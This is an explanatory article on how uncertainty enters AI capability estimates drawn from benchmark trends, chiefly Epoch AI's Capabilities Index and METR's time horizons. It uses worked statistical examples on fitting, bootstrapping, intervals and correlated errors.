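# Uncertainty in AI capability estimates read from benchmark trends

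## What it means to read a model's capability off a fitted trend

Researchers who follow progress in artificial intelligence often summarize a model's general ability as a single number, called a capability score, on a scale shared by many models. They can't observe this score directly, so they infer it from the model's test results using a statistical fit, in which a program adjusts a line or curve until it passes as close to the data as possible. The scores of successive leading models have risen along a fairly steady line when plotted against release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the best-known version of this line with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development. The overall trend is much better established than any one model's position on it.

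### Why raw scores do not line up across years

Capability trends are fitted to scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 80% on a benchmark is easy to understand but hard to compare with anything else, partly because benchmarks saturate. Once strong models score near the top, the benchmark barely separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Evaluators then move to a harder test, so models from different years are scored on different tests, and 90% on the old one can't be compared directly with 20% on the new one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an extreme example. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely produce a coherent paragraph, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, could write complex programs, and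 no single benchmark had questions easy enough for the first and hard enough for the second.

A fit across many models avoids this problem by using overlaps. Suppose ten models took both an old test and a new one, and all ten scored far lower on the new one. The new test is probably harder, and the size of the drop indicates by how much. A chain of such overlaps can link two models that never took the same test. The technique comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, where it is called item response theory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes the technique's purpose as separating true ability from the difficulty of the test, which an average accuracy cannot do.

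The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one of the two scales of this kind that dominate the discussion. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one general scale. The fit estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks, and models that do well on harder benchmarks get higher values. Epoch AI sets the units by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between values are meaningful. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a value. Because all the data are fitted together, a new result for one model can change the values of others whose own results have stayed the same. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra's value is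 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. Its general value averages over this 6-point difference, which is larger than the 4 points separating the top three models.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in hours instead. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times people with professional experience on the tasks, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long a model can work alone, and it is not a clean boundary between tasks the model can and cannot do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about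 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used through mid-2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

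Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but using human time limits METR to tasks that people have attempted or whose length they have at least estimated. The ECI can include almost any benchmark, but Nguyen and Fithian note that the resulting number is harder to interpret. They also point out that the time-horizon fit doesn't use release dates. METR adds the dates afterwards, for plotting, so the method doesn't assume the steady growth seen on its chart.

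### The statistical terms, in one example

A girl throws a ball at a basket, ten times from each of five distances. She scores nine times from one metre, eight from two metres, five from three, two from four and once from five. A *logistic curve* is an S-shaped curve for a probability that slides from near 1 to near 0, or the other way, as some other quantity changes. The one that best fits her fifty throws is

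p = 1 / (1 + e^(1.2 × (d − 3)))

where d is the distance in metres and p the chance of scoring. It crosses 50% at three metres. Call that her half-distance; a time horizon is the same construction with task length, on a logarithmic scale, in place of distance.

Three metres is the *point estimate*, the single best value from the fit. At two metres the curve gives 77% and she scored 80%, so the *residual*, the gap between the observed value and the fitted one, is 3 percentage points. If she threw on another afternoon with the same skill, her scores would differ slightly by chance, and the fit might give 2.8 or 3.3 metres. The *standard error* is the typical size of this random error in the estimate, which is 0.3 metres for these fifty throws.

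The *bootstrap* estimates the same quantity without requiring her to throw again on a second afternoon. We write each throw on a slip of paper, draw a slip, record it, put it back, and repeat until we have fifty records. Some throws will appear more than once and others not at all. We then refit the curve, repeat the whole process a thousand times, and see how much the half-distance varies. Because the method only reuses throws she already made, it can't detect an error in the tape measure, which would affect every redraw.

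A 95% *confidence interval* extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the point estimate, here from 2.4 to 3.6 metres. If the assumptions behind the fit hold, 95% of the intervals built this way over many afternoons would contain her true half-distance. *Appendix 1. Item Rating Level Statistics*, from the American occupational database O*NET, uses the same arithmetic. It treats a skill rating as imprecise when its standard error exceeds 0.51, because 1.96 times 0.51 is about one point on the rating scale.

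A *credible interval* comes from a Bayesian fit, which starts from a stated belief about girls of her age and updates it with the fifty throws. The interval contains 95% of the resulting probability, so if we accept the starting belief, there is a 95% probability that her half-distance lies inside it. The right name for an interval depends partly on what the analyst is trying to determine and on statistical philosophy, as Liu and Yang remark of intervals for psychological test scores.

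The *prediction interval* gives a range for a new individual. Suppose her coach has measured many children and fitted a line of half-distance against age. At age ten the line is at 3.0 metres, with a standard error of 0.1, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 3.2 metres. Individual children typically fall half a metre above or below the line. The prediction interval for a ten-year-old who has yet to throw a ball has to include that scatter, so it runs from about 2 to 4 metres. Measuring more children would narrow the confidence interval but leave the prediction interval almost as wide.

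### Three readings of one number

The coach can report the half-distance of the girl who threw fifty balls, guess the newcomer's, or say that a child is good for her age. Published claims about AI models fall into the same three kinds, but the wording often makes it hard to tell which one is meant.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate is based on the model's own results and does not use its release date or the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) explains why the interval is so wide. To bracket a model's ability, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence to limit the upper end of the interval.

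In January 2026, before that model existed, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, estimated the best horizon that models would reach by the end of the year. This is a different kind of number, a value *predicted for an untested model* from a date. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the doubling rate from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat under 20 hours. She allowed for possible acceleration and settled on a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The width of this range can't be compared directly with that of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, which is wider but is a 95% interval, while hers covers only 60% of her probability. By March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

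Such a prediction can use training compute, the amount of calculation spent on building a model, or another index in place of the date. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon when the ECI launched. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5, which would make 3.2 doublings. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, that gives about 21 hours for Astra without it having attempted any METR tasks. At 4 points per doubling the estimate would be 36 hours, and at 6 points it would be 14 or 15. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam also objects that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overstate the length of real research task a model can manage. A narrower interval would not answer this objection, because it concerns what the benchmarks represent.

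The last kind of claim is a *judgement that a model lies above or below the trend*. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. At one doubling every six and a half months, that would have grown to about six and a half hours by the release of Opus 4.6, two and a half months later. Opus 4.6's point estimate of 12 hours is well above this, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes six and a half, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 also has a wide interval. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. The judgement can also depend on the scale. When METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm in May 2026, Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same model was not far off trend on the ECI.

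Different errors enter each reading.

| Source of error | Estimated from own results | Predicted from a trend | Judged against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks or benchmarks the model took, and luck on them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shape of the curve and the difficulty scale | Yes | Yes, through the models behind the line | Yes, though errors common to all models partly cancel |
| Height and slope of the trend line | No | Yes | Yes |
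| Scatter of individual models around the line | No | Yes | Yes, as the yardstick for what counts as unusual |
| Conversion from one index to another | No | Only where the prediction starts from another index | Only where the comparison uses a converted value |

### Knowing a slope and knowing a point

Thomas Kwa co-wrote the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon. Writing for METR in January 2026, he said the paper's most important results were the slope of the long-run trend (one doubling every six to seven months) and its extrapolation to a horizon of one working month, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model". The published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa said he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half.

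Both statements can hold because some models are placed too high and others too low, and these errors largely cancel in the slope. A factor-of-two error in one model is also small compared with the total rise, since horizons that double every six and a half months grow about two-thousandfold in six years.

For a straight line the standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the typical error of one point, tᵢ the release date of model i and t̄ the average date. Imagine twenty models released at even intervals over six years, with horizons that truly double every 6.5 months. Let the estimate of each horizon be off by a random factor that stays below two in either direction 95% of the time, which is the historical size of METR's error bars by Kwa's account. Counted in doublings, s is then 0.51. The square root comes to 8.1 years, and the standard error of the slope to 0.063 doublings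 a year, against a true slope of 1.85. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 6.1 to 7.0 months. Anyone using these data would know the pace of progress to within about 7% and no single model to better than a factor of two. Real models also scatter around the trend, which enlarges s; if it were twice as large, the interval would be 5.7 to 7.5 months.

Kwa gives the example of GPT-2, whose horizon might be half a second or three seconds. In the invented data set, raising the oldest model's horizon by the same factor of six changes the doubling time from 6.5 to 6.9 months.

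Re-analyses of METR's real data show the same contrast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final results. It is a pseudonymous forum post, and its author says AI wrote almost all of the code. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task suite, individual horizons changed by between −57% and +55%, while the long-run doubling time stayed within its earlier interval.

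Errors cancel only when they differ at random from model to model. An error that makes every horizon 30% too long doesn't change the slope, but it never averages out of the points. An error that grows with task length also distorts the slope, because the newest models' estimates depend on the longest tasks. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so consistently misjudging their length could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

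A short window also makes the slope less certain. Six models from a single year, with the same errors as the twenty invented models, would give a doubling time anywhere between 4 and 18 months. Estimates of recent acceleration have this problem in a milder form. In November 2026 METR reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) gave the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 times.

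## How benchmark scores become a capability score with an error

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the S-shaped curve from the basketball example but replaces distance with the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. The coach could measure distance directly, but nobody knows a benchmark's difficulty beforehand, so the fit estimates both difficulties and capabilities from the same scores.

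### The curve for one benchmark

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score μ of a model on a benchmark as

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises or falls on either side of that point.

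Two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, show the effect of the slope. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

Solving the equation for C turns an observed score s into an estimate of capability:

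C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 65% on WeirdML. The first score puts the model's capability at 149.9, which is 4.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The second puts it at 153.1, which is 7.7 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The two estimates differ by 3.2 points, and a sensible average has to account for how noisy each one is.

### Estimating all the parameters together

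*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The fit had one unknown for each model and two for each benchmark, 255 in total, or about five scores per unknown.

The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the expected scores, unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Any such fit therefore needs two conventions, one for the zero point and one for the size of a unit. During the fit, Epoch AI makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of one. It then converts the results to the familiar scale.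 As with the time horizon, the fit does not use release dates. It does not use training compute either.

Real scores scatter around the curve, and the fit has to describe that scatter as well. It uses a beta distribution, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of

2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

Here σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at an expected score of 50%, and it has a separate value for each benchmark. If σ_b is 0.05, a model's score is typically 5 percentage points away from an expected score of 50%, but only 2.2 points away from an expected score of 95%. A beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first clips all scores to between 0.001 and 0.999.

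Luck on a finite set of questions produces noise of the same shape. On a test of n independent and equally hard questions, σ_b would be 1/(2√n), so a value of 0.05 corresponds to 100 questions. MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark with about 16,000 questions, would have a σ_b of only 0.004 if luck were the only cause. Any noise beyond that must have other causes, such as differences in prompts and tools, or a model being unusually good at the subject. Epoch AI's prior for a typical σ_b, set before fitting any scores, is centred on 0.1.

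That guess is one of the fit's priors, or starting assumptions. The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range. For slopes and noise levels, the fit estimates the spread of the priors from all the benchmarks together, which pulls the slope and noise level of a benchmark with few scores towards typical values. A program then draws several thousand sets of values, each with a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Sets that agree better with the scores and the priors are drawn more often. A model's published ECI is its average capability across these draws, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

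Epoch AI notes that capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in this fit. In draws where a hard benchmark has a higher difficulty, the models that did well on it also tend to have higher capabilities. A model's interval therefore includes uncertainty about the benchmarks as well as the noise in the model's own scores.

### The error from a single score

For one benchmark whose difficulty and slope are already known, the error is easy to derive. The curve rises by αμ(1 − μ) for each extra point of capability, so dividing the noise in the score by this steepness converts it into ECI points:

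error in C = 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)) / (αμ(1 − μ)) = 2σ_b / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

This approximation holds for small errors. With ARC-AGI's published slope and an assumed σ_b of 0.05, a capability estimate from one score has a standard error of 0.95 points at an expected score of 50% and 2.2 points at 95%. For WeirdML, with the same σ_b, the standard error is 2.5 points at 50%. Doubling σ_b to 0.1 would double all of these errors.

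The noise in the score shrinks near the top, but the curve flattens faster, so the error in the capability estimate grows as a benchmark saturates. On ARC-AGI, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, while a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to 2.5. The table applies the formula to models of different strength, again with σ_b at 0.05 for both benchmarks.

| Model's ECI | Expected ARC-AGI score | Error from ARC-AGI | Expected WeirdML score | Error from WeirdML |
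|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145.4 | 50% | 0.95 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 150 | 72% | 1.1 | 59% | 2.5 |
| 155 | 88% | 1.5 | 68% | 2.7 |
| 160 | 96% | 2.3 | 76% | 2.9 |
| 165 | 98% | 3.8 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 170 | 99% | 6.3 | 88% | 3.8 |

A steep benchmark measures capability more precisely than a shallow one, but over a narrower range. On these assumptions, the two are equally informative for a model with a score of about 163, close to the leading models of 2026. WeirdML, the shallower benchmark, is more informative for any stronger model, although it is much less informative at 150.

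How fast the error grows depends on the noise assumed near the ends of the curve. It grows faster in a toy version of the index that keeps the noise constant along the whole curve than in the Epoch AI fit, where the noise shrinks toward the ends. In the toy version, a score of 50% on the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics questions, puts a model at 161.6 plus or minus 0.75, and a score of 95% puts it at 176 plus or minus 4. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.20 and noise of about 3.8 percentage points. With the same slope and the same noise at the midpoint, the shrinking form would give plus or minus 1.7 at 95%, which is still more than double the error at 50%. The shrinking form is probably closer to the truth, since real scores scatter less near the ends than in the middle.

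Epoch AI gives a model an ECI only if at least four of its normalized scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. This rule makes sense under the formula, because the error from a benchmark is 1.7 times its minimum at a score of 90% and five times its minimum at 99%. Four scores within the limits guarantee some results from the informative part of the curve. Epoch AI also keeps a qualifying model's other scores, including those near 0 or 1.

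### Adding benchmarks

Independent estimates combine by adding their precisions, where precision is one divided by the squared error:

1 / error² = 1 / error₁² + 1 / error₂² + …

In the earlier example, the ARC-AGI score of 72% gave a capability estimate of 149.9 with an error of 1.06, and the WeirdML score of 65% gave 153.1 with an error of 2.62. Weighting each estimate by its precision gives a combined estimate of 150.4 with an error of 0.98. WeirdML gets only 14% of the weight, and adding it reduces the error only from 1.06 to 0.98. A second benchmark as informative as ARC-AGI would have reduced it to about 0.75.

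With n equally good and independent benchmarks, the error shrinks by a factor of the square root of n. Sixteen benchmarks, each with an error of 0.95, would give 0.24. This holds only if a model's residuals on different benchmarks are uncorrelated, but in the data they are correlated. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers read this as weak evidence that the companies optimize for different skills.

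If a model is unusually good at programming for its general level, it will tend to beat its expected score on every programming benchmark in the index. Five such results repeat much of the same information. When the errors of any two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, and each benchmark alone has an error of e, the error of their average is

e × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

The first term under the root does not depend on n, so it sets a lower limit on the error. The table uses an invented correlation of 0.3 and an error of 0.95 for a single benchmark.

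| Number of benchmarks | Error if independent | Error with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

At this correlation, no number of benchmarks gives more information than 3.3 independent ones. The ECI's likelihood, the part of the fit that compares scores with the curve, has no term for shared residuals. Given a model's capability, it treats the remaining scatter on each benchmark as independent. Several similar benchmarks can therefore make an interval narrower than it should be.

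In an extreme case described by Ho and colleagues, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty gives the same questions about twice the weight in the fit, though nothing new has been measured. Fits to individual questions, the usual form of item response theory, depend on a similar assumption. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) assume that questions are independent when they calculate standard errors for a model's ability, and that models are independent when they calculate standard errors for a question's difficulty. They warn that dependent questions and related models can violate these assumptions. Related models are common, since companies often release several versions built on the same base.

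### Why the strongest recent models have the widest errors

Epoch AI scores Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, at 154.1 with a 90% interval 3.3 points wide. It scores Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released three days later, at 161.6 with an interval 5.8 points wide. Both models were new, so age does not explain the difference in width. Among recent models, the interval tends to widen as the score rises, from 2.3 points for GPT-5.1, at 149.6, to 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5, at 162.5.

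Saturation explains part of this. A model with a capability score of 162 gets near the maximum on most of the benchmarks that separated the models of 2024 and 2025. As the ARC-AGI column showed, results near the maximum give little information about how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. The informative results come from the few benchmarks hard enough to match the model's capability.

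The difficulties of those benchmarks are also the least certain. Up to this point the error formula has treated difficulty and slope as known. If they have errors of their own, and those errors are independent, the total for one benchmark is roughly

error² = (error from score noise)² + (error in D)² + ((C − D) × relative error in α)²

An error in a benchmark's difficulty shifts the capability estimate by the same amount. An error in the slope matters more the further the model's capability is from the difficulty. For example, a 10% error in ARC-AGI's slope doesn't affect the estimate for a model scoring 50%, but it adds an error of 1.4 points for a model scoring 95%, which is 14 points above the difficulty.

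Suppose the best existing model, with a capability score of 150, scores 5% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is then 164.7 if its slope is 0.20, or 169.6 if its slope is 0.15. The older results hardly help to distinguish the two slopes, because a model at 145 would have an expected score of 1.9% with the first and 2.4% with the second, and noise would hide so small a gap. If a much stronger model then scores 50%, its estimated capability is either 164.7 or 169.6, depending on the slope, and running the same model on the benchmark again would not show which estimate is right.

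Ho and colleagues describe this problem in their own data. The newest benchmarks had few high scores, so most points lay on the flat lower part of the curve. They thought the fit probably overestimated how difficult these benchmarks were, and they found larger uncertainties for them. Overestimating the difficulty would tend to raise the apparent capability of the first models to do well on them.

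Running the existing models more times can't solve this. Takayama and Shimizu point out that the precision of a question's difficulty estimate depends mainly on how many distinct models answered it. Repeated queries to one model only reduce the noise in that model's answers. Even with tens or hundreds of models, they expect the estimates to be much less precise than those human testing programmes get from their large samples. The same reasoning applies to whole benchmarks in the ECI. A new and very hard benchmark may have useful scores from only a handful of models. Its difficulty estimate becomes more precise as later models reach the steep part of its curve, and the capability estimates for earlier models can then change too.

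Very weak models have even wider intervals. Epoch AI gives LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, a value of 96 with an interval about 18 points wide. The hard benchmarks added since then provide little information about it because it would score close to zero on all of them. Its value is also far from those of the two models that define the scale.

### The two models without error bars

The published tables give no interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-5, the two models that set the ECI's units. Their own test results are as noisy as anyone else's. They have no error because Epoch AI rescales every draw of the Bayesian fit so that these two models land exactly on their assigned values. If C is a model's capability on the raw scale inside the fit, then

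ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

where C_Sonnet and C_GPT-5 are the raw capabilities of the two anchors in the same draw. The uncertainty about the anchors doesn't disappear. The rescaling moves it into everyone else's interval, and each of those intervals describes a position relative to the two anchors.

Suppose GPT-5 got somewhat lucky on its benchmarks, so the fit puts it one point too far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rescaling then shrinks the 21-point gap between them to 20. GPT-5 still scores 150, but a model that should score 160 gets 158.6, and one that should score 140 gets 139.5. The error grows the further a model is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

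The same arithmetic shows how the anchors affect the width of the intervals. If every model's raw capability, anchors included, has an independent standard error of one ECI point, the standard error after rescaling is 1.2 points for a model at 140, halfway between the anchors, 1.9 at 160 and 3.1 at 100. Part of the extra width at both ends of the scale therefore comes from the choice of anchors, and anchors nearer the top would give the newest models narrower intervals without any new test results. Real errors are not independent, because models that took the same benchmarks share the errors in those benchmarks' difficulties. Shared errors probably help explain why GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5 in both score and origin, has a narrow interval. Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as it adds models and benchmarks.

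### From least squares to the Bayesian fit

The curve has stayed the same since the 2025 paper, but the fitting method has changed. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which picks the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of squared gaps between expected and observed scores. They added a small penalty on large parameter values to stabilize the fit. Least squares gives a single best value for each parameter, so error bars need a separate calculation, and those published at different times do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calls least squares the previous method and says the general index is now Bayesian. The change came after the paper appeared in late 2025, but the documentation doesn't give a date.

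The two methods weigh scores differently. Least squares gives a miss of two percentage points the same weight anywhere on the curve, while the Bayesian fit assumes misses are smaller near the ends and gives the same miss more weight there. If a model scores 50% on one benchmark and 95% on another with the same slope and noise, the 95% score has about one twenty-eighth as much influence on the model's estimated capability as the 50% score under least squares, and about one fifth as much under the Bayesian fit. Unlike least squares, the Bayesian fit also gives noisy benchmarks less weight. Switching methods could therefore change capability estimates even if no score changed, most of all for models with many scores near the top or bottom of the curve.

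Epoch AI still uses least squares, the older method, for the index's mathematics and software engineering values. It takes the difficulties and slopes from the Bayesian fit, then uses least squares to re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in each field. GPT-6 Astra's separate values for the two fields therefore depend on both methods.

Epoch AI's published values shifted between an earlier table and the one from summer 2026. That earlier table drew on 1,123 evaluations of 147 models, with intervals computed by bootstrap. The models below appear in the earlier table under a single setting.

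| Model | Earlier ECI | ECI in summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |

These shifts can't all be attributed to the change of method, because Epoch AI had also added models, benchmarks and scores in the meantime. Separating the two causes would require applying both methods to the same set of scores. Some shifts were large compared with the stated errors. For example, the earlier value for Kimi K2 is below its 2026 interval of 137.4 to 142.4. Some models with close scores also changed order. OpenAI's o3 was 1.7 points behind Grok 4 in the earlier table, even at its higher reasoning setting, but 0.2 points ahead in the later one, which gives one value per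 model.

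## How the sample of tasks limits what is known of one model's time horizon

METR's time-horizon fit takes a task's difficulty from the time a skilled person needs to complete it, whereas the ECI has to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Each model's curve in METR's fit therefore has only two unknowns. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sample of tasks. METR has a few hundred, and only those near the limit of a model's ability help much in locating that limit.

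### From attempts to a horizon

METR's task suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families of similar tasks among them, each containing one to twenty tasks. Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps of software work that take a person half a minute or less, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 31 take eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

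A model typically attempts each task eight times, though METR describes six as its routine for new models. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model separately. A short way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the task's length in skilled-human time, p the chance of success, and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

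The fit picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any chance of success:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, values close to those for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. A steeper curve brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

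A shallow curve also makes the 50% horizon sensitive to small errors. Suppose the model with a 12-hour horizon had passed 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%. With β still at 0.6, its estimated horizon would nearly double, to 23.6 hours, if results on the other tasks did not constrain the curve.

### Why the bootstrap starts with families

METR computes its 95% intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. The program draws task families with replacement until it has as many as the suite contains, then draws tasks with replacement within each drawn family and attempts with replacement within each drawn task. It then recalculates the weights and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons.

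On average, a redraw leaves out about 29 of the 79 families. If success on one family greatly raises a model's horizon, the refits without that family will give lower horizons and the interval will widen. Drawing tasks from one common pool would almost never leave out a whole family of 20, and it would treat those 20 results as independent evidence. They provide less evidence than that when the tasks call for the same skill, because a model that can do one can usually do the others.

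The formula for correlated benchmarks also applies to tasks. If tasks come in families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, then 30 tasks provide as much information as ten unrelated ones. METR also allowed for similarity within families when it tested how well different curves predict unseen results. It held out whole families, so that no curve was tested on tasks from a family it had been fitted to.

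### Why more attempts help so little

Results from repeated attempts at the same task are even more correlated than results from different tasks in the same family. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, each with the chance of success that a version of METR's curve assigns to a task of that length.

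Any given model would be expected to always pass or always fail a large share of the tasks in the suite, because most are far too easy or far too hard for it. The gap between the expected and observed shares is much larger for tasks near the model's time horizon. Eight attempts that each had a 50% chance of success would all have the same result less than 1% of the time, but GPT-5 always passed or always failed about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

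This can happen even if the attempts don't influence one another, because tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for a model, and the curve uses only the length. If a task suits the model, most of the eight attempts will pass. The later attempts add little to what the first one showed about that task, and nothing about how the model would do on a different task of the same length.

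Suppose a model is sure to pass a third of the tasks near its horizon, is sure to fail another third, and has a 50% chance of passing each of the rest. The table gives the standard error of its success rate on such tasks, assuming each task comes from a different family.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 | 12.9 |
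| 15 | 8 | 120 | 10.9 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 10.6 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 7.9 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 5.9 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 4.6 |

Going from one attempt per task to eight reduces the error by about a sixth, and going on to a hundred reduces it hardly any further. Spreading 120 attempts over 30 tasks instead of 15 helps far more. An analyst who treated the 120 attempts on 15 tasks as independent would report an error of 4.6 points, less than half the real error.

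METR avoids that mistake in its interval by drawing tasks before attempts. It also avoids it in its curve by fitting only the share of attempts passed on each task, so extra attempts don't increase a task's weight. In their own fit, Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate the correlation between attempts and use it to reduce the weight of tasks that a model attempted many times.

METR provided a partial check with real models when it reran five of them on its first suite using a new testing system. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 moved from 289 to 270 minutes, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 56 to 59. Two others changed by about a third: Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0. These differences include any effect of the new software as well as luck in the attempts. Even so, all the new values fell well inside the old intervals, and the upper end of the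 interval for Opus 4.5 was about 12 times the lower end. When METR compared the two systems on the larger January suite, the horizons of three models differed by one to three minutes.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on two suites

The December 2025 estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, based on METR's first task suite, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Some lopsidedness is normal on a scale of hours, because an error of a factor of two in either direction around five hours gives a range of 2.5 to 10 hours. But this interval was lopsided even in ratios, since the estimate was 2.7 times the lower end and the upper end was 4.2 times the estimate.

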